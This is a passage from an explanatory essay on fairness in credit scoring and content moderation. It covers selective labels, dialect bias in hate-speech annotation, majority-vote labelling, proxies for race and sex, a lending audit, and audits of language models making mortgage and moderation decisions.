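A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail. A court likewise can't learn whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back for trial.

Lenders don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so repayment data can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Only 53,367 of them led to loans, and 8,644 of these loans, or 16 per cent, ended in default. The default rate for everyone who applied would have been 2 per cent if all the refused applicants would have repaid, and 89 per cent if none would have. The true rate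 is surely far from both extremes, but estimating it requires assumptions about people LendingClub never lent to.

Training on past underwriting decisions, as Earnest allegedly did, gives every application a label, but not a record of repayment.

Selective labels can also make a fairness test give the wrong answer. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a measure based only on accepted applicants misses any disparity among the rejected. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay. In the past, the lender approved 80 of them from group A but only 40 from group B. It now tests a new model:

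| Reliable people the new model refuses | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Among those approved in the past** | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| **Among those refused in the past** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| **Among everyone** | 18 of 100 (18%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

The lender has repayment data only for the top row, so it would conclude that the new model has equal false positive rates. In fact the model wrongly refuses people from group B almost twice as often. Only metrics that ignore repayment, such as demographic parity, avoid this problem.

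Lenders can fill the gaps with another model's predictions, but that model has usually learned from approved applicants too. Blattner and Nelson instead used refused applicants' other debts. More than 90 per cent of applicants had another loan or a credit card, so the researchers could see whether someone refused a mortgage later fell 90 days behind on a car loan, for example. This assumes that people who keep up with smaller debts would also keep up with a mortgage. The two were closely related among approved applicants, but that can't prove the same is true of refused applicants.

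Blattner and Nelson also studied applicants near the threshold, using the fact that American banks lend more just before regulators' periodic examinations of whether they serve their local communities. If a bank makes ten extra loans before an examination and sees three extra defaults, the default rate among these borderline borrowers is 30 per cent. The actual rates were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. Comparing only borderline borrowers avoids the problem of inframarginality, and the results give little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. Lenders can therefore apply much the same standard to everyone and still turn away many reliable minority applicants, because noisy scores make it hard to tell who is reliable.

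### How refusal keeps a file thin

Today's refusals also affect tomorrow's data. In an invented example, a lender estimates risk by a simple rule:

estimated risk = (2 + years with a default) ÷ (10 + years on record)

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15 per cent. Dana and Eli are both 22 and equally reliable. Dana's parents added her to their credit card when she was 18, so she already has four years of credit history, while Eli has none.

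| Age | Dana's estimated risk | Eli's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| **22** | 14% (approved) | 20% (refused) |
| **25** | 12% (approved) | 20% (refused) |
| **30** | 9% (approved) | 20% (refused) |

Each year of repayment lowers Dana's estimated risk, while Eli's stays the same. The lender never gives him a loan, so it gets no evidence that its estimate is wrong. If his file then records an unpaid phone bill but not the bills he paid on time, his estimated risk rises to 27 per cent. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, young adults' repayment histories usually start to diverge when phone or utility bills go to debt collectors, before any trouble with mortgages, car loans or credit cards.

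Blattner and Nelson raise the possibility that unequal access to credit produces unequal data, which then keeps access unequal. They call this "credit score hysteresis" but do not measure it. The Minneapolis Fed reports that gaps in credit scores between racial and income groups exist at the start of adulthood and shrink only modestly with age. A feedback loop would help explain why the gaps last, but so would lasting differences in income and family support. The loop cannot fully explain gaps that exist before most people have applied for much credit.

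A lender with a higher threshold could break the loop. After four years of repaying someone else's loan, Eli would be down to 14 per cent. But a loan can also leave a borrower worse off, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) builds this into a simulation of lending:

new score = old score + step × (chance of repaying − ½) × chance of approval

With a step of 100 points, a person with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and an 80 per cent chance of approval gains 32 points. With the same chance of approval but a 30 per cent chance of repaying, the person loses 16. Anyone the lender is certain to refuse neither gains nor loses points. The formula is an assumption, not a finding about real borrowers, but it correctly implies that extra lending builds up a group's records only if enough of the new borrowers repay.

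### When a dialect gets the label "offensive"

In moderation, every post in the training data has a label, but the label may be wrong more often for some writers than for others. The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use at least sometimes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday" in this dialect. Perspective, a comment-scoring service, rated the dialect version 95 per cent toxic and the other version 6 per cent.

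Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. In both, tweets with more signs of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and examined its errors on tweets that the workers had considered harmless, comparing those in African American English with those in "white-aligned" English, which is more typical of white users.

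| Training collection | Harmless tweets flagged: African American English | Harmless tweets flagged: white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| **About 25,000 tweets** (flagged as offensive) | 46% | 9% |
| **About 100,000 tweets** (flagged as abusive) | 26% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African American English, at 94 per cent, than on white-aligned English, at 88 per cent. This accuracy and the 46 per cent figure can both be true only if the workers labelled at least 87 per cent of the dialect tweets in the test as offensive or hateful. A classifier that flagged nearly all of them would therefore usually match the labels. The collection method probably contributed, because the creators searched for tweets containing terms from a list of hate speech, and such a search also picks up friendly uses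 of the same words.

The 46 per cent figure may be too low, because if a worker wrongly labelled a friendly tweet as offensive and the classifier flagged it, the test counted the flag as correct.

The software that detects the dialect looks for particular words, some of which are also rude, so a link between dialect and offensiveness may have been inevitable. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using a different set of tweets, from users who had stated their own race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled Black users' tweets as offensive 1.5 times as often as white users'. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison still relies on the assumption that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections and found a disparity in the same direction in all five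 (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out whether the workers' labels depended on what they knew about the writer. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of workers. One set saw only the text. Another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the last was asked to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

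| Workers saw | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the text** | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| **The likely dialect** | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| **The likely race of the author** | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The workers therefore labelled the same words differently depending on what they knew about the author. (The fall from 26.9 to 23.2 per cent could be due to chance.) This is strong evidence that some of the original labels came from misreading, but it can't show which labels were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Speakers of the dialect would be better judges of what the tweets meant.

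Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. A follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs than to those of other annotators. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), the study also found that annotators with such beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The same annotator's labels can therefore train a model both to remove Black users' posts and to leave up attacks on them.

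Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue that collecting more text would not be enough to solve the problem. English has the most training data of any language, yet classifiers still misread one of its dialects. They point to an earlier test in which four models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs. They attribute this gap to training data that included plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

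### Language models as annotators

Developers can now use a language model to label posts instead of paying people. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama-3, both now several generations old, label seven collections of posts, and then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers again flagged posts in African American English more often than posts in standard American English, and had a higher false positive rate for them.

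When Okpala and Cheng mentioned the dialect in their instructions to a language model, the disparity grew, and a larger share of African American English tweets received a label such as "hate" or "abuse". Sap and colleagues' human workers had become more lenient when the dialect was mentioned. A remedy that works on people may therefore worsen the disparity when used with a language model, and developers would need to test it on the model they use.

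Language models can also be asked to play annotators from different backgrounds. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models in these roles show biases that differ significantly from those of human annotators. Role-playing models are therefore a poor substitute for a panel of human annotators.

### Whom does the annotator pool protect?

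Annotators can understand a post and still disagree about whether it should stay up. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed about half a million judgements by 16,221 Americans on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They compared people who had rated the same comment, and adjusted for age, education and politics. Women wanted to remove 33 per cent of comments and men 30 per cent. White respondents wanted to remove fewer comments than Asian (39 per cent), Black (35 per cent) or Hispanic (33 per cent) respondents.

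Women were more willing than men to remove comments, and Asian respondents were more willing than white respondents, even though they rated the comments no more toxic. Telling annotators more about a comment's author would not settle this kind of disagreement.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 people drawn from the respondents. For each comment, the simulation followed the decision of one team member who had rated it. The researchers measured how much removing comments reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 per cent. With a team that matched the American population, the reduction was 17.5 per cent for women and 14.9 per cent for men. With a team that matched Reddit's mostly male moderators, it was 12.1 per cent for women and 15 per cent for men.

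In all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried, Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, at 10.6 to 13.5 per cent. They wanted more comments removed than white respondents did, so greater tolerance does not explain the result. Other people would often leave up the comments that Black respondents found most toxic. When five moderators voted on each comment, Black respondents remained less protected than white respondents until about 60 per cent of the moderators were Black. The corresponding figure for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents was about 70 per cent.

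These percentages come from a simulation, not a real platform. The respondents were paid online workers who had no platform rules to apply, and the comments were chosen to include many disputed ones. The basic method may also exaggerate how much a group gains from having its own members as moderators. Each comment had only about five raters, so a moderator's own rating could make up much of her group's score, unless the calculation left it out. But the pattern persisted under the voting rules, which used estimated decisions by many more moderators.

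The outcome also measures only how much harmful content readers avoid seeing, so a team could get a perfect result by deleting everything, including writers' harmless posts.

### What a majority vote leaves out

Developers usually combine several annotators' answers into one label by majority vote. Suppose 30 per cent of people in group A would remove a certain comment, but 80 per cent of people in group B would, perhaps because it insults them. The result depends on how many annotators come from each group:

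| Share of annotators from group B | One annotator says "remove" | Majority of 5 says "remove" | Majority of 21 says "remove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| **50%** | 55% | 59% | 68% |

Suppose group B makes up a fifth of the population and considers a comment harmful, while everyone else considers it harmless. Even if the pool of annotators represents the population perfectly, a majority vote will usually label the comment harmless. Adding annotators is a sensible way to reduce careless mistakes, but here it makes group B's view even less likely to prevail. The majority's view then determines whose standard applies, although nobody asked the annotators to decide that.

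The finished dataset contains only the label "harmless", which looks the same as a label that all 21 annotators agreed on. Developers treat it as the truth when they calculate accuracy, false positive rates and equalized odds. A model that leaves the comment up is therefore scored as correct, and a test for missed attacks on group B will not count the comment. Meta's use of a third reviewer to break ties has a similar weakness. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) makes a related criticism of the usual statistics for annotator agreement, which treat all disagreement as error.

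A majority vote treats all disagreement among annotators the same way, though only some of it is error. If an annotator has misunderstood a dialect, the developer should correct the label or ask someone who speaks the dialect. But annotators can also understand a comment and still disagree, and then no further fact about the comment will make one side right.

Developers could instead keep every annotator's answer, with some information about the annotator, and train a model to predict how different people would judge a new post. Chen and Lee recommend a version of this called jury learning, in which the developer specifies which groups the model should reflect and in what proportions. For the comment above, 40 per cent of a jury that mirrors the population would favour removal, compared with 55 per cent of a jury split equally between the groups. The platform would still have to choose between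 the juries, but it would know it was making a choice, and outsiders could ask it to explain why.

Keeping the answers separate may also improve the predictions. Urbinati and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on labels from one part of the population made less uncertain predictions than a model trained on majority labels. Some of a model's uncertainty about disputed posts may therefore come from merging different standards into one.

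The practical difficulty is finding enough annotators from small groups. With five randomly chosen annotators per comment, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the pool would have no annotator on 77 per cent of comments. Developers would have to recruit more of its members or predict their answers from few examples. They would also have to allow for disagreement within groups, since a fifth of group B in the example would leave the comment up.

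The choice of people for a jury of labellers also depends on what the jury is meant to recognise. People whom a post might hurt are well placed to recognise an attack, while those who speak like its author can more easily tell when it is a joke. For a tweet in African American English that seems to insult women, these could be two different juries, and a platform would have to decide how much weight to give each.

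## Does leaving out race and sex make a model fair?

A platform that chooses its annotators by race or sex uses those traits on purpose, whereas American lenders have to keep them out of their scoring models. Researchers call the lenders' approach blindness, or fairness through unawareness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the legal term "anti-classification" and define it roughly like this:

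decision for person 1 = decision for person 2, whenever the two differ only in protected traits

### The case for blindness

Under this definition, a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same income, debts and payment record get the same decision at the same price. Equalized odds does not guarantee this, because it compares group averages, and a lender could satisfy it while treating these two people differently. Supporters of blindness think people should be judged on their own conduct and not on what others of their race or sex have done.

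An inspector can also easily check whether a model leaves out race by reading its list of inputs. Nobody has to record applicants' race, choose between more than twenty fairness metrics or decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate.

The rule also protects against abuse. A lender allowed to use race to correct scores could instead use it to lower them out of prejudice and present the result as statistics. Even a model built in good faith can learn from biased records. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector* (2018) reports interviews with people who build models for public bodies. A senior academic had asked one criminal justice modeller why the team ignored something as predictive as race. The modeller called leaving it out "an ethical decision". The team could measure only convictions, and if courts convict one race more readily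 than another for the same conduct, a model that uses race will treat the difference in convictions as a difference in offending.

Sargeant and Magnusson point out that British law has no general ban on considering a protected trait. Leaving out protected traits also doesn't prevent every abuse. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of literacy tests, which kept Black Americans from voting until the 1960s without mentioning race.

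### How other inputs give the trait away

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men with identical credit records apply for a loan. Five per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men would default. The model's inputs leave out sex but include three facts about each applicant's shopping that do not affect repayment. Each fact is true of 60 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men, and within each sex the three are unrelated to one another.

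| Facts true of the applicant | Women | Men | Chance the applicant is a woman | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 216 | 27 | 89% | 5.6% |
| **2** | 432 | 189 | 70% | 6.5% |
| **1** | 288 | 441 | 40% | 8.0% |
| **0** | 64 | 343 | 16% | 9.2% |

One of these facts raises the chance that an applicant is a woman from 50 to 67 per cent, and all three together raise it to 89 per cent. A model trained on past repayments would learn that applicants for whom more of these facts are true default less often. If the lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 7 per cent, it approves 648 women and 216 men without knowing anyone's sex. It also refuses 352 women whose shopping resembles men's, although their actual risk is 5 per cent, the same as the other women's.

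A single input can be enough to reveal a trait that was left out of the model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a name on a CV. It also cites browsing history as a combination of inputs that reveals a person's gender.

Ordinary credit data may reveal much less. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict gender from the other data in 30,000 Taiwanese credit card records. The best AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and the models did better with age and marital status included. Their models for predicting default came close to equality between women and men on the usual metrics, so the leaked information seems to have had little effect on outcomes, though the researchers present the leak as proof of structural bias. Race is easier to infer if a model has names and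 addresses, the inputs that BISG uses.

To remove every proxy, lenders would first have to decide what counts as one. Nearly every useful input is at least slightly related to race or sex, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note. A narrower definition from the Federal Reserve covers only inputs that predict the target *because of* their link to a protected group. The three shopping facts would qualify. Length of credit history would not, because it is related to how a person has handled debt as well as to age. Under the official US commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, intention now matters too. According to the text quoted on the National Consumer Law Center's website, a neutral criterion counts as a proxy only if someone designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. Shopping facts that a lender added purely for accuracy would presumably fall outside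 that definition.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a statistical test instead. (Sharma works for Upstart but does not describe the company's own methods.) The test finds the value of an input that points most strongly to a group, because a correlation across all applicants can miss a value that identifies only a few of them. An auditor might flag any value at which 95 per cent of people belong to the group. But this would demand far more evidence for small groups. If the group makes up half of all applicants, such a value has to be 19 times as common among members as among others. If it makes up 3 per cent, the value has to be 614 times as common. Sharma therefore keeps this ratio, *B*, the same for every group and calculates the cut-off from it:

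cut-off = *B* × group's share ÷ (1 − group's share + *B* × group's share)

With a ratio of 19, the cut-off is 95 per cent for the larger group and 37 per cent for the smaller one.

The test examines one input at a time. Each of the three shopping facts in the example is only twice as common among women as among men, so each would pass, although the combination of all three is eight times as common among women. Upstart's monitor had the same difficulty with combinations.

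### Flexibility without proxies

Machine learning can widen a gap between groups even if it doesn't reconstruct anyone's race. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two effects of replacing a traditional model with a machine-learning one. The new model may be better at working out excluded traits from the remaining inputs, which the paper calls triangulation. It may also be more flexible, and so better at finding how an input is related to default.

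Suppose a traditional model can only draw a straight line between income and risk, and that equal numbers of applicants have low, middle and high incomes:

| Income | True risk, found by the flexible model | Estimate from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20% | 18.5% |
| **Middle** | 8% | 11% |
| **High** | 5% | 3.5% |

A lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10 per cent would reject middle-income applicants if it used the straight-line model and approve them if it used the flexible one. If most white applicants have middle incomes and most Black applicants have low ones, switching to the flexible model widens the gap in approvals. Adding race to the model would not change its predictions, because in this example people with the same income have the same risk of default, whatever their race.

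Fuster and colleagues predicted defaults on American mortgages with both kinds of model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market that used these predictions, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mainly because of its flexibility.

The study is partly out of date because lenders' models now often use thousands of inputs, according to Coots and colleagues, which gives them more information from which to infer race. But the result still counts against the idea that removing proxies would remove the disparity, since most of the increase in these mortgage data came from something other than proxies.

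### When the same record means different risks

If the lender in the shopping example removed its three proxies, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 7.5 per cent, the average of 5 and 10. With a threshold of 7 per cent, the lender would refuse all 2,000 applicants, including 1,000 women whose risk is only 5 per cent. The proxies had let the model recover part of the real difference in risk between women and men. Removing them would leave the model with less information about sex, as supporters of blind models want, but would also make its estimates for women less accurate.

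A blind estimate averages the groups' risks, weighted by group size, so it is closest to the larger group's risk. Suppose that, among applicants with the same record, 90 per cent are white, with a 10 per cent risk, and 10 per cent are Black, with a 15 per cent risk. The blind estimate is 10.5 per cent, which is half a point too high for the white applicants and 4.5 points too low for the Black applicants.

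One reason for such differences is that an input can be informative about only one group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical firm whose managers rate salesmen honestly but give every saleswoman the lowest mark. A model without data on sex would rely on the ratings, because they predict sales for half the staff. If the data included each person's sex, the model could learn to ignore the ratings for women.

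A risk score that ignores sex can overstate the risk that women will reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in a Florida county. Fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who relied on the score would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court has approved this on grounds of accuracy.

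*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from survey data on 18,000 American adults. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. For a slim 30-year-old Asian patient, a model without race gave a risk of 1.15 per cent, but the true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2 per cent. Leaving out race would deny a worthwhile screening to nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients and give about 9 per cent of white patients one that was not worthwhile. The researchers accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medicine, such as resisting the belief that race is biological destiny.

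A more accurate risk estimate helps a patient whether it is higher or lower than before, but a loan applicant usually wants a lower estimate, even if the higher one is right.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

The audit by Coots and colleagues measured how leaving out race and sex affected actual borrowers. It covered 79,251 funded three-year personal loans from 2019, and the researchers had every input that the lender's model used. The lender estimated race by BISG and sex from first names. The researchers then compared the lender's annual returns on loans to each group. These returns should be about equal across groups if the prices match the risks.

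| Borrowers | Annual return | Defaulted | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 8.3–8.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| **Hispanic** | 8.3–8.8% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| **Asian** | 8.3–8.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| **Black** | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| **Women** | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| **Men** | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Women paid almost the same interest rate as men but defaulted less often, so the lender earned more from them. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid a slightly lower rate.

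To find out why, Coots and colleagues wanted to compare the lender's risk scores with borrowers' actual outcomes, but the lender withheld the scores. They instead built their own model from the same inputs, again without race or sex. It was accurate for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

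The reconstructed model might make errors that the lender's model doesn't. To check, the researchers used the interest rate as a stand-in for the hidden score, since the lender charged more when it expected more risk. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. So the lender's model probably made the same errors.

A second model, which included estimated race and sex, was calibrated for every group. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the blind model, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen almost no reason to prefer it. But the researchers predicted that using it would lower approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by 1.5 points for women and about 1 point for the other racial groups. It would also raise average interest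 rates by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. American law forbids lenders to use such a model.

Coots and colleagues tested two other explanations for the unequal returns, one of which was the lender's caution about risk. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups and had some of the highest targets, so caution should have made their loans *more* profitable.

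The other possibility was that Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers. The researchers used the later applications to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and the gaps remained. This estimate is less certain than the observed returns because it relies on predicted profits for loans that many people never took out.

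They could not establish why borrowers with the same inputs had different risks. One suggestion is that some borrowers have relatives or friends who can help with a payment in a bad month, and credit files don't record that support.

The audit covers one lender and doesn't measure whether it refused people fairly. Race and sex were estimated, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are. The three-year loans from 2019 also fell due during the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' repayments more than others'. Sharad Goel is an author of all three works with the most direct case against leaving out race or sex, on reoffending, diabetes and loans. But Bakker and colleagues used separate data and found the same error for Black borrowers in a national credit score, and Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores overstated women's risk among borrowers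 with poor credit. The main contrary evidence comes from Blattner and Nelson, who found no such error by race among mortgage applicants.

Leaving out race and sex at this lender gave Black borrowers cheaper loans than their risk implied and women more expensive ones. The two errors had opposite effects on the prices Black women paid, but within each racial group the lender still earned more from women than from men. Race and sex may therefore need separate rules. A legislator could let lenders use sex but not race, which would correct the overcharging of women without directly raising prices for Black borrowers. But this would abandon the simple rule of excluding both, and someone would have to decide which traits to exempt from the ban.

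Supporters of blindness also have a good objection to the second model, which would charge a Black applicant with a spotless record more than a white applicant with the same record, solely because of her race. Its predictions would be accurate for Black borrowers on average but might still be wrong for her. Better information about individuals would address both sides' objections, but Coots and colleagues don't know which facts would close the gap or whether a lender could collect them.

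### Slurs and speakers

In content moderation, the corresponding question is whether a model should be given information about who wrote a post. Meta's policy lets people use a slur about themselves, so whether a post is acceptable depends partly on its author's identity. Suppose 1,000 posts use an anti-gay slur in the same sentence. Gay people wrote 400 of them, of which 5 per cent are attacks, and other people wrote 600, of which 90 per cent are attacks. A model given only the sentence assigns every post a 56 per cent chance of being an attack. If the platform removes posts with a chance above 50 per cent, it removes all 1,000, including 380 harmless posts by gay people. If the model also had information about the authors' identities, the platform would leave up all 400 posts by gay people, including the 20 attacks.

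Knowing the speaker is not always enough. In Dorn and colleagues' tests, telling language models who the author was helped only a little.

Platforms also have reason not to collect this information. A list of users' sexualities would be dangerous in countries that punish homosexuality. A model could instead rely on what users choose to reveal in a post or profile, but someone who wants to abuse gay people can falsely claim to be gay.

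## What changes when a language model makes the decision?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of general text, rather than from a lender's repayment records or a platform's labelled posts. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. To have it decide on a loan or a post, a company writes instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, and adds the loan application or the post.

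A lender that uses a language model may never choose a target outcome for it to predict. The model has not learned how often this lender's borrowers default. Its assessment of an applicant's risk is based on what people have written about money, houses and neighbourhoods, on its developer's later training, and on the prompt.

The threshold is also hard to find. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had models answer mortgage applications with a single letter, A for approval or B for refusal. A model gives each letter a score, and the higher score decides:

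approve if score for A > score for B

Before instruction training, Google's Gemma 3 approved every applicant, however poor their credit, probably because "A", the letter for approval, is more common than "B" in ordinary text. The trained version approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, but no lender had chosen the point at which it switched from refusing to approving.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, note that language models are usually worse than established methods at predicting credit risk from tables of figures. Lenders have more reason to use the models to extract facts from documents, and those facts can then go into a conventional score. A bias in how the model reads the documents could affect the score.

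### Moving an application to another neighbourhood

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 American mortgage applications from 2023 that real lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. It paired each application with a copy set in a mostly white neighbourhood that had a similar average income and was in the same metropolitan area. The copy kept the applicant's income and debts, the loan, and its size relative to the home's value, and changed only the two lines giving the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population.

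Four open models, which anyone can download, assessed both versions under four prompts, making 267,936 evaluations. Under the plain prompt, three of the four rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The gap was largest in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected about 55 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34 per cent of the other version of the same applications, a difference of 20.6 percentage points.

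The other three prompts warned against bias. The table gives the average gap in refusals across five states and three groups, in percentage points, for two of those warnings:

| Model | No warning | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| **Llama Open Finance 8B** | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

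Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood halved the gap for Llama 3.1 8B but slightly widened it for Qwen. A general request for fair, lawful decisions raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Mentioning dialect in the instructions had similarly backfired with Okpala and Cheng's labelling models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a warning may make a model pay more attention to the neighbourhood without stopping it from using that information.

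The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons for refusal. When Mistral refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it listed 3.5 reasons on average for the original and 2.6 for the copy. It included "other" for 51 per cent of the originals and 8 per cent of the copies. "Other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. An auditor who compared only refusal rates would have missed the difference. Llama Open Finance, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history.

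The models' reasons also had little in common with those of the lenders who had refused the same people. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap like this:

overlap = number of reasons both gave ÷ number of reasons either gave

If the lender cited only debt and the model's output listed debt, collateral and "other", the overlap is one third. Average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

The audit tested small models outside a working underwriting system. They had no lender's procedures to follow, no human reviewer, and no information about credit scores, savings or employment, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. The prompt stated the minority share of the population, so the audit shows what the models did with an obvious proxy, but not whether they would have found a hidden one. The prompt format also differed from the one used in the models'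 training, which may have changed how strongly they responded to the warnings. The audit is better evidence that a fairness instruction needs testing than that any lender's software discriminates.

### Changing the applicant's name

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Gemma 3 approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. It made different decisions on the two applications in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

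The researchers then looked inside the model. Gemma 3 processes a prompt in 48 layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers for the next. For each layer, they calculated:

average difference = average of (numbers with the Black name − numbers with the white name)

The size of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. Even near its peak, it was only about 1 per cent of the size of the numbers themselves. It could have been a by-product of the calculation that did not affect the decision.

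To find out, Tripathy and Buckmann changed the numbers while the model was working, a technique called steering:

new numbers = original numbers + strength × average difference

They tried this on 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. In the middle layers, at a strength of 40, it turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. As a control, they repeated the test with differences between two white names or two Black names, which had much less effect. The difference between white and Black names therefore carries something related to race that the model's decision can depend on.

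But approvals were equal in normal use, where a push 40 times the usual size does not occur. The effect was also lopsided. Pushing refused applications with Black names in the "white" direction rarely produced an approval. This might suggest a hidden prejudice, but in Qwen 2.5 14B the push worked best on applications with Black names. "Biased internals" is therefore a strong description of the result. The experiment shows that the model retains information about race that could affect a decision if something else changed. Tripathy and Buckmann brought out a racial gap on purpose, so a lender that rewords its prompt or retrains its model would need to test outcomes again.

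The same study found that Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the widest gaps in the neighbourhood audit, treated Black and white names equally. The two prompts differed in several ways, and only the one with names included a credit score. Still, a lender that tested this model only by changing names could easily have concluded that it was safe to use with neighbourhood information.

### Standards that come with the model

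In moderation, a platform that chooses a language model also chooses its idea of hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 groups with stock phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful and the rest neutral or positive. They compared seven systems: four general language models, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. They deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech. These are six of the systems' average scores, from 0 to 1, for the same hateful sentences about two groups:

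| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral's moderation service** | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| **Perspective** | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| **OpenAI's moderation service** | 0.42 | 0.81 |

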